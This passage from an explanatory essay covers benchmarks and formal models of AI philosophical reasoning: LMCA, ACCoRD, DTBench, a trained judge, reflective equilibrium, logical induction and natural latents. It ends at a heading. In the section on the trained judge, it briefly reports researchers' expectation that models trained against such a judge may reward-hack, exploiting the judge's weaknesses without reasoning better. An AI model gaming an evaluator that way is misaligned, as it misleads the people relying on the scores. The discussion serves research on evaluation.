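Cooper and colleagues also give 85 as the highest score they would expect on LMCA, but this textbook calculation only illustrates how such a ceiling arises. They say they based their estimate on agreement among the experts, and Epoch AI adds that the data came from the set of about 50 critiques with four to six raters. The earlier paper estimated a ceiling for its distance measure more directly, by treating the group's average after discussion as the truth and measuring how far Cooper's ratings were from it. The distance was 0.126 for her first ratings and 0.079 for her rechecked ones. The 85 may come from the same procedure,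 with a correlation in place of a distance.

Both methods could mislead if the experts share a prejudice. In an invented example, 60 per cent of the variance in ratings comes from the true quality of the critiques, 12 per cent from a taste that all the raters share and 28 per cent from individual error. Two raters' scores would still correlate at 0.72. The scores of a judge who rated only true quality would correlate with each rater's at √0.60, or about 0.77, while those of a judge who also copied the raters' taste would reach about 0.85. A model could therefore score higher than a perfect judge of quality by learning the raters' taste.

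### Consistency without answers

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether answers to related questions, given by separate instances of the same model, could all be right together. This doesn't require expert opinion about which arguments are good. Models generated nearly 14,000 constraints, of 18 types, specifying which answers are consistent. Only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved by hand count towards the index.

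One type of constraint requires that P(A) ≥ P(A and B). Let A be "insects can suffer" and B be "insect farming should be illegal". Suppose one instance of a model gives A a probability of 40 per cent, and another gives "A and B" 55 per cent. The numbers can't both be right, since A is true whenever A and B are both true. A bookmaker could make a Dutch book against someone who held both opinions, as with the two tickets on rain.

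ACCoRD can show that something has gone wrong even if nobody knows whether insects suffer, so it provides some of the feedback that Leahy thought philosophy lacked. But it can only detect faults. A person who is certain that only humans can suffer, and accepts everything that follows, is consistent. A model that gives both A and the combination 50 per cent also satisfies this constraint. Cooper and colleagues use the test cautiously, treating inconsistency on a set of questions as a reason not to trust a model's reasoning on those questions.

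Consistency may not improve steadily as models get better at other things. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tested whether the probabilities that language models assign to related statements obey logical rules. The models often failed, especially with negation, and the larger ones were sometimes less consistent than the smaller ones. According to the paper, this doesn't mean the larger models are worse reasoners overall. But it is a reason to doubt that consistency can stand in for a measure of reasoning quality.

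### Decision theory with known answers

The third test, DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what a predictor or a copy of the agent has done. Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of them, and Cooper checked every answer. According to Epoch AI, random guessing scores 40 per cent.

Philosophers can agree on the answers to some questions about a disputed subject. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99 per cent of the time. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by the results one should expect on learning that one had done it. Taking only the closed box then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. Philosophers who would take both boxes agree that evidential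 decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, but they deny that people should follow the theory.

DTBench has a further 130 questions about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, but doesn't include them in the score. Leaving them out is sensible because they have no agreed answers. But Dai complained that many philosophers choose both boxes and can't recognise good philosophy about the problem. A model could answer all 407 scored questions correctly and still favour either one box or both.

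### The combined score

The index gives LMCA a weight of 60 per cent and the other two tests 20 per cent each. Cooper and colleagues expect an ideal model to score about 85 on LMCA and 100, or very nearly 100, on the others, so the highest overall score they expect is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±2.1. Claude Fable 5, also from Anthropic, scored lower, even though it did better than Opus 5 on many general benchmarks and the researchers substituted Opus 5's answers where Fable 5 refused to respond. Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the DTBench questions correctly, which leaves little room for that test to separate strong models.

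Models with very different abilities could get the same total. A model could reach 73.6 with perfect scores on ACCoRD and DTBench and 56 on LMCA, or with the LMCA ceiling of 85 and an average of 56.5 on the other two. The LMCA score alone is therefore a better measure than the total of whether a model can judge arguments.

Scores on the index had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. The researchers loosely predicted from this trend that LMCA would start to saturate around August 2027. Models would then agree with the experts about as well as the noise in the ratings allows, so the test could no longer show which of two good models judged arguments better.

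### Whose judgement is it?

Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so at most 679 critiques can have more than one, and over half have a rating from only one person. The likely reason is that rating is slow. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the note that accompanied an early release, gives the time for one rating as several minutes or more, and sometimes over half an hour.

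All four people who rated the whole validation set work at Redwood Research, and three of them also helped design the other tests or made or checked the answers for them. This is similar to passing the measurement milestone trivially by choosing judges who all had the same teacher. The earlier paper acknowledges that other raters might have produced different results.

The researchers share the dataset with outsiders only on request, which helps keep it out of models' training data. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used 747 human-written critiques from it to check whether a new kind of training had damaged models' judgement. The prompt behind the published scores was not public, so the team wrote its own and could compare its models only with one another. Such studies use Redwood's ratings as the standard, so they don't test whether people elsewhere would give the same ratings.

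### Predicting ratings without explaining them

A model can get better at predicting expert ratings without producing any reasons. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers used a few hundred expert ratings to train an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to read a critique and immediately output a single-digit rating. On critiques the model had not seen, training closed about half the gap between the original model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had not simply memorised phrases.

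Before training, the model gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29 per cent of the model-written critiques that the expert rated 0.1 or lower, but to only 10 per cent of equally bad critiques by people. One explanation is that it gave high scores to fluent, confident writing even when the argument was bad. Another is that the researchers had filtered the model-written critiques with other models before adding them to LMCA, and such filtering tends to keep the bad critiques that models overrate. After training, the model scored none of the bad critiques 0.9 or more.

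Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques, which can be enough for a judge to achieve a high correlation with an expert. If an expert rates four critiques 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, a judge who rates them 0, 0, 1 and 1 correlates with the expert at about 0.98, despite giving the same score to the critiques the expert rated 0.7 and 0.9. Philosophers mostly need help with disputes such as Newcomb's problem, where both sides have respectable arguments, and rarely with rejecting nonsense. LMCA's raters also found their own scores hardest to determine precisely in the middle of the scale.

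The trained judge is a black box in Dai's sense. It would still help a research programme, because people can measure things they can't yet explain, as they did with thermometers long before they had a good theory of heat. But a computational theory of philosophical reasoning should also explain why a critique deserves 0.3 instead of 0.7. Under the rubric, for instance, adding a mistaken example to a sound critique should usually lower its correctness score without changing its strength score. Researchers could test a theory by making many such changes and checking how well it predicts which scores will move, and by how much. A model that had learned only what good critiques tend to look like would probably predict these changes badly.

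The researchers also want to use judges like this one to train models to argue better. They expect "reward hacking to be a major challenge", where a model may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses without reasoning any better. Dai saw the same danger in training an evaluator and then searching for the arguments it rates highest. LMCA already allows a small version of this search, in which one model writes a new critique and another rates it after seeing three rated critiques of the same position. Cooper and colleagues find these ratings fairly accurate, but don't yet count them in the index.

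### Reconstructing moral arguments

LMCA's raters disagreed most often about what a text was claiming, so extracting an argument from a text matters for scoring it. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill with three articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy on the main theories of ethics. A language model extracted arguments from the articles, and reviewers discarded about a third of these arguments as unfaithful, trivial or badly supported. The tested models then received an argument's premises and had to supply its conclusion, or the reverse.

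The score, F1, combines precision, the share of a model's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a model lists four possible conclusions and one is right, its precision is 1/4, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.4. Twelve leading models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. Kierans and colleagues read one model's reasoning and found that it often lost points for reasons unrelated to ethics. For example, it listed too many conclusions, or it split "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two claims and the automatic grader matched neither.

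Five models were retested with clearer instructions. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to look for raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. With the best instructions for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68, though choosing those instructions after seeing the scores exaggerates the improvement. Giving all five the same improved instructions raised their average from 0.51 to 0.58. Much of the original score therefore measured how well a model inferred the format the grader required.

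Models found conclusions almost as well without the source text, and often better. They apparently knew these famous arguments already, so the test can't separate reconstruction from memory. The grader was also unreliable. Its agreement with a human, corrected for chance using Cohen's kappa, was 0.52. If they would agree on half the cases by chance, this means they agreed on 76 per cent. Kierans and colleagues also note that they have no human scores for comparison. So far the test provides less evidence about moral reasoning than about how easily a grading method can distort results.

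### Comparisons, essays and proofs

Other researchers avoid numerical ratings by asking which of two arguments is better. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 models make such comparisons and set them against experts' choices, separately for logic, rhetoric and the handling of opposing views. They turned the comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument i a strength sᵢ such that

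P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

An argument of strength 3 should thus beat one of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Raters who use this method don't have to agree on what 0.6 means, which would help in the middle of LMCA's scale. Scoring logic and rhetoric separately also makes it easier to notice when a judge has rewarded style.

Researchers who study automatic essay marking have often neglected that distinction. *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*, a review of their work, finds that they measure language and rhetoric far more often than logical cogency. Many of the studies report close agreement between models and human markers, but the results can change with the wording of the prompt. High agreement may therefore mean only that models and markers both respond to good prose.

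A proof checker can make some of the judging unnecessary. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. It records each argument's premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion, and that claim can have its own objections. Where an argument has a formal version, the program Lean checks the logic. Lean could confirm that if Smith has a justified true belief without knowledge, then justified true belief is not enough for knowledge, but hardly anyone has disputed that step. A person or a model would still have to judge whether Smith lacks knowledge, and the prototype's tools for assigning probabilities rely on that judgement.

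### How close is the measurement milestone?

LMCA's ratings are already good enough to show that some judges are better than others at predicting how Redwood's experts will rate a critique. The earlier paper compared pairs of critiques of the same position and penalised a model for ranking them in the wrong order, more heavily when the expert saw a larger difference. GPT-5's average penalty was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings, and the difference was several times larger than the margin of error. A theory of how these experts evaluate critiques could be tested on the same data, and a poor theory would score badly.

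The ratings cover only attacks on positions, which are only part of what philosophers do. LMCA could score Gettier's counterexample to a definition of knowledge, but it has no rubric for a replacement definition. A theory could therefore do well on LMCA and still be useless for recognising a good solution. Millgram observed that philosophy's established results are mostly negative or conditional, and the reason for this may also make critiques easier to rate.

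The milestone also requires independent judges, and a fairly cheap experiment could show how far Redwood's raters are from being independent. Philosophers from other institutions and traditions would rate the 52 validation critiques without discussing them. Some might reject the rubric itself. A phenomenologist, for example, could object that it favours short, precise objections over patient description of experience. If the outsiders accept the rubric, their ratings can help to separate true quality from Redwood's taste. In the invented example above, the ratings of an outsider who was as reliable as Redwood's raters but didn't share their taste would correlate with theirs at 0.60, compared with 0.72 between Redwood's own raters. If the real correlation with outsiders were 0.30, a judge who saw only true quality could score no more than about 55 on LMCA, and a model that scored 80 would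 do so largely because it shared Redwood's taste.

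## Do formal models capture how arguments are weighed?

Redwood's raters give a critique a score such as 0.3 or 0.7, but they have no rule that would lead someone else to the same number. A computational theory would need such a rule, and another for revising beliefs after weighing the argument. Two formal theories have explicit rules for parts of this process. One is a model of reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting general principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit. The other, logical induction, assigns probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

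### Goodman's circle

Goodman described reflective equilibrium in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. People amend a rule of inference if it permits an inference they refuse to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend. Freivogel (2023) recounts in *Virtuously Circular* that Goodman admitted this looks circular but considered the circle virtuous. John Rawls later named the method and made it prominent in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

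Some philosophers, including David Lewis, have treated reflective equilibrium as the method of philosophy in general. In *Reflective equilibrium*, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) take its popularity as a sign that it suits how many philosophers are inclined to work. That makes it a natural candidate for a theory of philosophical reasoning. But most descriptions left open how to choose the principles and what it means for principles and judgements to fit together, and Williamson doubted that the idea had a core anyone could work out. In response, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) wrote down exact rules and ran them on a computer in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*.

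### Sentences, links and scores

In their model, a topic is a fixed pool of sentences and their negations, linked by a list of deductively valid arguments. An invented pool about knowledge might have six sentences, not counting negations:

- the definition "every justified true belief is knowledge";
- four verdicts about ordinary cases, for example that a woman who sees rain through her window knows it is raining;
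- the verdict that Smith knows about the coins.

If the facts of each case are taken for granted, the definition implies all five verdicts.

A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. These cannot include both a sentence and its negation, but they can contradict each other in ways that are apparent only from the links. A theory is a set of principles from the same pool of sentences, and it must be fully consistent. Its content is everything the principles imply, including the principles themselves.

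Each combination of commitments and theory gets a score. With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues used in their examples, it is

0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

The three parts are

- account = 1 − (a/N)²;
- systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)²;
- faithfulness = 1 − (f/N)².

N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations. Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments. The value of a is 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, plus 0.3 for each implication on which the person has no view. Systematicity compares the number of principles, p, with the number of sentences in the theory's content, c. Faithfulness depends on f, the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed.

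The process then repeats two steps:

1. Keep the commitments fixed and choose the theory that gives the highest score.
2. Keep the theory fixed and choose the commitments that give the highest score.

It stops when neither step changes anything. If several options tie for the highest score and the current one isn't among them, the computer picks one at random.

### Would the model have given up the old definition?

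Suppose a reader of Gettier starts with the four ordinary verdicts, denies that Smith knows, and has no view on the definition. If the theory is the definition, it contradicts one of the reader's commitments and implies one thing the reader has no view on, the definition itself, so a is 1.3. Account is then 1 − (1.3/6)², or 0.953. The theory has only one principle and the reader has given up no commitments, so the other two parts are 1 and the total is 0.984. The best theory without the definition scores 0.844.

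The first step therefore selects the definition. In the second step, the reader adopts it and must either keep denying that Smith knows, which would lower account to 0.972, or change that verdict, which would lower faithfulness to 0.972. Account has the larger weight, so the reader decides that Smith knows after all. The score rises to 0.997 and the process stops.

Weatherson thought this response might be right, but most epistemologists rejected it. The definition survives partly because, in the model, a theory loses as much for failing to imply a commitment as for contradicting it, whereas philosophers usually consider a counterexample much worse than a gap. The definition would remain the model's theory even if the reader started with ten counterexamples instead of one.

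Small changes to the set-up can change the result. If account and faithfulness swap weights, the reader adopts the definition but still denies that Smith knows, which contradicts it. The reader's starting view was consistent, so the process has made it worse in this respect.

We can return to the original weights and add a seventh sentence, "knowledge is justified true belief that isn't true by luck", which implies the four ordinary verdicts and that Smith does not know. As a theory, this sentence scores 0.997 in the first step, compared with 0.982 for the old definition, and the reader ends up with a perfect score of 1. But if the reader also accepted the old definition at the start, the two theories tie and the computer chooses between them at random.

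These results depend on how the example translates the debate into sentences, and other translations are possible. Under any translation, though, somebody has to put Smith's case and its link to the definition into the pool before the process begins. Finding that case and seeing the link was Gettier's contribution. The model also can't generate the rival definition, so it doesn't explain where new concepts come from.

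### A longer run

Beisbart and colleagues worked through an abstract example with seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and the negation of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and the negation of 4, so it is incompatible with sentence 1. An imagined person starts by accepting 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which are consistent, but neither sentence 1 nor sentence 2 implies all of them.

| Step | Result | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
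|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Theory | Principles 2 and 3 | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.970 |
| 2. Commitments | Accept everything the theory implies, which means rejecting 4 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3. Theory | Principle 2 alone | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4. Commitments | Stop accepting 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

Sentence 3 is useful as a principle at first, when the theory fits the commitments poorly. Because the formulas square the errors, each error adds a larger penalty when there are already several others. Once the fit has improved, the penalty for leaving one commitment unexplained is smaller than the penalty for keeping a second principle.

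The score can never fall, because each step has the option of changing nothing. Since the pool is finite, the process must eventually stop, and an observer can tell when it has. Schmidhuber's General Turing Machine gives no such signal. The model also doesn't fit Dai's picture of philosophy as a debate with no fixed number of rounds, because it doesn't let anyone add objections along the way.

In the first step, principles 1 and 7 would have scored exactly as well as 2 and 3. Two people with the same initial beliefs and rules could therefore end up with incompatible theories because of one random choice.

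### Does the process find the best states?

Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random starting points, using the links in this example. In 95 per cent of runs, the final state had the highest score possible for that starting point. Three quarters of these highest-scoring states were full equilibria, in which the theory also implies all the commitments and nothing else. When they used four chosen starting points and varied the weights at random, 88 per cent of final states had the highest possible score, and 65 per cent of those were full equilibria.

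These results are less impressive on other sets of links. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants on 200 randomly generated sets of links. Combined with different starting points and weights, this made 576,000 set-ups. The pools were still small, with six to nine sentences plus their negations.

*Global Optima and Fixed Points*, a chapter of their work, gives the main results on whether the process finds the best states. In the original model, 76 per cent of the distinct final states were best states, but the process reached only 49 per cent of all best states. This second share varied from 17 to 72 per cent, depending on the weights. The process can miss best states because it changes the theory and the commitments in turn, while reaching a better state may require changing both at once.

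Full equilibria were much rarer than in the first simulations. At the two settings closest to the original weights, only 10 and 22 per cent of runs ended in one, compared with about 71 per cent in the earlier test with random starting points. This is probably because the original example has two principles that each neatly cover about half the topic. Nobody knows whether real philosophical topics usually have principles like these.

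When the initial commitments were consistent, 96 per cent of the original model's distinct final states also had consistent commitments, compared with only 46 per cent when the initial commitments were inconsistent. Freivogel and Cacean point out that frequent failures to remove inconsistency could support the old objection that reflective equilibrium turns bad beliefs into other bad beliefs.

### What the weights decide

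Depending on the weights, the original model removed anywhere from none to all of the initial inconsistencies. It removed none when faithfulness had a weight of 0.8 and the other two parts 0.1 each, and all of them when account had the 0.8 instead. Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and its defenders have replied that it removes contradictions. Beisbart and colleagues observe that both claims depend on weights nobody had specified, which made much of the debate premature.

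The results also depend on the shape of the formulas. Freivogel and Cacean found no motivation for squaring the errors, so they tried variants without the squares. They proved that if account has more weight than faithfulness in these variants, every best state is a full equilibrium. If faithfulness has more weight, every best state keeps all the initial commitments. In the original model, only about 12 per cent of all best states were full equilibria. Whether a philosopher using the model should change a belief could therefore depend on an exponent that nobody has justified.

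Beisbart and colleagues mention that one set of weights might be characteristic of the method, the topic might determine the weights, or each person might choose their own. The last option makes it easy to fit the model to almost any change of mind after the fact. Researchers could guard against this by fitting the weights to some historical debates and using them unchanged to predict others. This would test whether the model meets the prediction milestone. A normative theory would also need a reason for the weights that doesn't depend on what philosophers have done.

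Even with fixed weights, the model often has no unique answer. *General Ensemble Properties*, another chapter of the assessment, reports that 62 per cent of set-ups with the squared formulas had more than one best state. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* uses a separate model of a whole community. Each member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria.

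This is a problem for the agreement milestone if reflective equilibrium is the right account of philosophy, though partial agreement might still be enough for some purposes. The project page *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes simulations in which Richard Lohse used the model to look for conditions that make an "overlapping consensus" likely. Rawls used this term for cases where people with different moral outlooks accept the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons.

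### What people must supply first

Freivogel acknowledges that this framework includes only deductive links and assumes that someone has already succeeded in expressing a person's beliefs as a set of sentences. Much philosophical disagreement is about these inputs. LMCA's raters, for instance, would have to settle on a reading of a text before anyone could apply the model.

The model also can't represent an argument as moderately strong. An argument is either a valid link or absent, and a person either accepts a premise, rejects it or takes no view. The model has nothing like the strength scores over which Cooper and Kastner disagreed. Beisbart and colleagues say it would be straightforward to let people hold some commitments more firmly than others, but they left this out to keep the model simple.

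Goodman's "grue" is a problem here too, because systematicity depends on the number of principles, and "all emeralds are grue" counts as one principle, just like "all emeralds are green". Beisbart and colleagues suggest excluding such predicates, and overly complicated principles, from the pool. As with Carnap's restriction on vocabulary, somebody must then decide which predicates are acceptable. Another shortcoming, according to Freivogel and Cacean, is that any theory with a single principle gets a perfect systematicity score, however little it implies.

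Computation becomes hard for larger topics. Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed moral questions such as whether someone may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Tanja Rechnitzer's reconstruction of that discussion uses 25 sentences. A person can accept each sentence, reject it or take no view on it, so every revision of the person's commitments would mean comparing 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, possibilities.

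Allowing only one sentence to change at a time reduced this to 51. But with that restriction, only 33 per cent of the distinct final states were best states, and the share fell as the pools grew.

The model has explicit procedures for two of Dai's three parts, evaluating and updating, although its updates change a person's beliefs but not the rules for weighing them. It does not yet meet the working-part milestone. The sentences in these simulations have no content, so the runs don't reproduce any known piece of philosophy. In the Gettier example, the model can adopt a better definition only if somebody has already written it into the pool, which is a failure under the milestone.

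A fairer attempt would use an obscure debate. People who don't know the outcome would choose the sentences and links from what was in print before the debate was settled, including many candidate principles that nobody later adopted. The weights would come from other debates. If the model then selected the principle that philosophers settled on, it would have reproduced how they evaluated the candidates, but not how they came up with them.

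### Betting on unproved statements

Logical induction doesn't need anyone to list all the links in advance. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI developed it in *Logical Induction* (2016) to describe good reasoning about mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or refuted.

Under ordinary probability theory, a reasoner can avoid every possible Dutch book only if it gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what it already accepts. It would have to know every theorem of arithmetic as soon as it accepted the axioms. No computer can do that, so Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker requirement.

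"Logical Induction" describes a market that sets a daily price for shares in mathematical statements. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as a probability. A separate process keeps producing proofs, which gradually settle the bets. The traders are computer programs that decide quickly what to buy and sell. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible winnings grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that none of these traders can exploit.

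Suppose that every day the market prices a new statement of the form "this distant digit of π is a 7" at 70 cents, and that one in ten of these statements is true. A trader who sells one share each day gains 70 cents nine times in ten and loses 30 cents the other time, for an average profit of 60 cents a day. To keep this profit from growing without limit, the market must eventually lower the price. If no efficient program can find a better pattern in these digits, the price must approach 10 cents.

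Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm for running such a market. The algorithm adds trading programs over time and limits how much each can lose. Every day it searches for prices at which these programs together could make almost no profit, however the open questions turn out. Programs that have made money can risk more, so they have more influence on later prices.

In the long run, the price of every statement is guaranteed to settle, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. Provable statements end at 1, refutable ones at 0, and those the axioms leave open somewhere in between. If an efficient program lists only theorems, the market eventually prices each new one near 1 when it appears on the list, even if a proof won't arrive for a very long time.

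### Why there is no deadline

These guarantees don't apply to any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days, so a market could give absurd prices for its first billion days and still qualify. Their own algorithm behaves more sensibly, but the guarantee doesn't show how close today's price is to the final one.

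It is also impossible to write a program that supplies the missing deadlines for every statement of arithmetic. Such a program would let us calculate each final price to any desired precision. We could then go through the statements in order, accepting each one or its negation, whichever clearly kept a positive probability together with everything accepted so far. This would be a mechanical method for answering every question of arithmetic without contradicting the axioms. Rosser proved in 1936 that no such method exists if the axioms are consistent.

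Like the General Turing Machine, a logical inductor therefore gives no signal that it has finished, because it can draw on an endless supply of statements and methods. The model of reflective equilibrium does give that signal, because people have fixed everything it can draw on.

### What would settle a philosophical bet?

A bet on a mathematical statement pays out when a proof appears, but a share in "Smith knows about the coins" might never pay out. The market would still eventually have to make the share's price consistent with the prices of related statements. ACCoRD checks a model's answers for this kind of consistency. But two markets could both be perfectly consistent and still settle on different prices for "insects can suffer", such as 20 cents and 80 cents.

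One could replace the source of proofs with a record of what philosophers conclude. But the proof process only adds statements, whereas philosophers change their minds. Dated statements would avoid this problem, because "most epistemologists rejected the definition in 1970" stays true if opinion later changes. A market in such statements would forecast philosophers' opinions, which is the aim of the prediction milestone, but it could not show whether those opinions were right.

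Logical induction offers a precise picture of the hidden state in Dai's model. If trading programs represent ways of reasoning, the hidden state is the amount of money each program has. Ways of reasoning that succeed gain influence, which changes how the market evaluates everything afterwards. The market therefore revises its methods as well as its beliefs, which the model of reflective equilibrium can't do. Nobody has to think of the methods in advance, since the algorithm eventually includes every efficient trading program.

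Those programs earn their money on statements that are eventually proved or disproved, but they also help set the prices of statements that will never be settled. The transfer milestone concerns whether success on the first kind of statement carries over to the second, and Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems don't establish whether it does in philosophy.

Logical induction doesn't meet the working-part milestone either. It is a good answer to a philosophical question about how to reason under mathematical uncertainty, but people found that answer, and the algorithm hasn't reproduced any philosopher's work. It is also far too slow to be practical. Researchers with a much faster approximation could try it on a debate that proofs partly settled, such as the one between Church and Gödel over calculability. They could give it the definitions and proofs available in early 1934 and see whether it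 favoured Church's proposal before the equivalence proofs. The algorithm could assign a probability to the claim that two exact definitions pick out the same functions, because a proof would eventually settle that claim. But no such proof would settle whether either definition captured the informal idea of a mechanical method, which was what Gödel doubted.

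## Can a theory say where new concepts come from?

The model of reflective equilibrium can replace the old definition of knowledge only if someone has already added a better one to its pool of sentences. In logical induction, someone must likewise choose the language in which the traders bet. People supply the concepts in both cases, so neither theory covers how a reasoner proposes ideas, which is one part of Dai's three-part model.

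Ruthenis gives the most explicit account of proposing, in the essay that also contains the best candidate for the boundary milestone. The essay won $6,000 in a 2024 competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reports that the competition attracted 90 entries, and includes the judges' criticisms. Dai was going to be a judge but withdrew because of timing.

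### Dividing up a subject

An ontology, as Ruthenis uses the word, divides a subject into parts that people can study separately. A good one has far fewer parts than a full description of the subject, gives fairly accurate predictions, and works for almost every system the subject includes. Economists, for example, can describe a market in terms of agents, resources and trades without mentioning the atoms in the goods.

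This would explain why philosophy seems never to finish anything. As long as nobody knows how to separate a subject from the rest of the world, thinking about it takes some knowledge of everything else, and people call that philosophy. Once someone finds suitable concepts, newcomers can learn the subject by itself, and it becomes a science. One of Dai's commenters thought philosophers were good at separating out manageable pieces for a science but bad at answering questions, whereas Ruthenis thinks philosophers solve a problem by separating out the pieces.

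### A formula for good concepts

Ruthenis takes the formal version from John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who studies abstraction. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be low-level variables, such as the states of small fragments of a spinning gear. Let H be a set of high-level variables, such as the gear's speed and material. H is a good set of concepts if, at least approximately,

P(Lᵢ | H and all the other Ls) = P(Lᵢ | H) for every i.

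Then someone who knows H learns nothing more about one fragment by examining the others. The Ls can also be separate things of one kind, such as individual trees. H is then what trees have in common, without details such as the number of leaves on a particular tree.

A small example shows how the formula works. A bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the other 10 per cent. Someone draws a coin and flips it twice. The probability of two heads is

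½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.41.

The first flip is heads half the time, so after one head the probability of another is 0.41 ÷ 0.5, or 82 per cent. Each flip is therefore evidence about the other. But if we know that the coin is of the first kind, the second flip has a 90 per cent chance of heads whatever happened on the first. So the flips are independent once we know the kind of coin, which is H.

The formula alone is too easy to satisfy. A complete record of the flips would also satisfy it, because anyone with the record already knows every result. Ruthenis requires an ontology to be compact, which should rule out such a record, but gives no exact measure of compactness.

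Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, solve this by adding a second condition, that any one of the observations alone must be enough to work out H. They call this condition redundancy and the independence condition mediation. A variable that meets both is a "natural latent". The complete record fails redundancy because one flip doesn't reveal the others.

The kind of coin doesn't do very well either if each observation is a single flip, since a guess based on one flip is wrong one time in ten. But if each observation is a batch of 11 flips, a guess based on whether heads or tails came up more often is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000, so the kind of coin is very nearly a natural latent of two such batches. Whether a concept counts as natural can therefore depend on how someone groups the data.

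Temperature is a more useful example. In a gas at equilibrium, you can estimate the temperature of the whole from any reasonably large chunk, and once you know the temperature, the detailed states of distant chunks are roughly independent.

### Translating between theories

Two people can make exactly the same predictions while using different concepts. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two observations, and each has a concept that makes the observations independent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice is guaranteed to be able to work out the value of her concept from the value of Bob's, whichever such concept he has, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

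To prove this, first suppose that Alice's concept is a natural latent. Each observation alone is then enough to determine it, so it is part of the information that the observations share. Bob's concept accounts for everything they share, so it must include hers. For the other direction, note that Bob might use the first observation itself as his concept. The two observations are also independent given this concept, because someone who knows the first learns nothing more about it from the second. Alice's guarantee must cover this case, so she must be able to work out her concept from the first observation alone. The same argument applies to the second observation.

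The theorem still works when its conditions hold only approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and Carol flips the coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000. She notes whether each batch has more heads or more tails. Someone who sees one batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. Most of this uncertainty comes from the roughly 6 per cent of coins whose bias is within 0.03 of one half. By the theorem, someone who knows only the bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority.

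Wentworth and Lorell hope scientists can use such results to check whether a concept will survive the next theory. If the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and the new one explains everything that connects them, the old theory's natural latents will reappear in the new one. This matters for the agreement milestone because it gives a reason to expect independently built models to share some concepts. Gödel wanted a reason of this kind before he accepted that the definitions of calculability had missed nothing. But the results require Alice and Bob to start with the same predictions, and it is often unclear what a philosophical theory predicts.

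An older definition of natural latents allowed H to contain random noise, while the stricter definition requires H to be computable from the data. Noisy versions are easier to detect, so researchers wanted to know whether, whenever a noisy version exists, there is also one that meets the stricter definition, with errors at most some fixed multiple of the noisy version's. This question took longer to settle. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof with a multiple of 9, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in it.

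In 2026, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell obtained a proof with a multiple of 1,771, in a form that the program Lean could check. Others soon reduced the multiple to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true figure is about 2. If the noisy version's errors total 0.001 bits, a multiple of 1,771 allows the clean version 1.77 bits of error, which is more than all the uncertainty about which kind of coin came out of the bag. A multiple of 2 would allow only 0.002 bits.

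### Concepts that carry over

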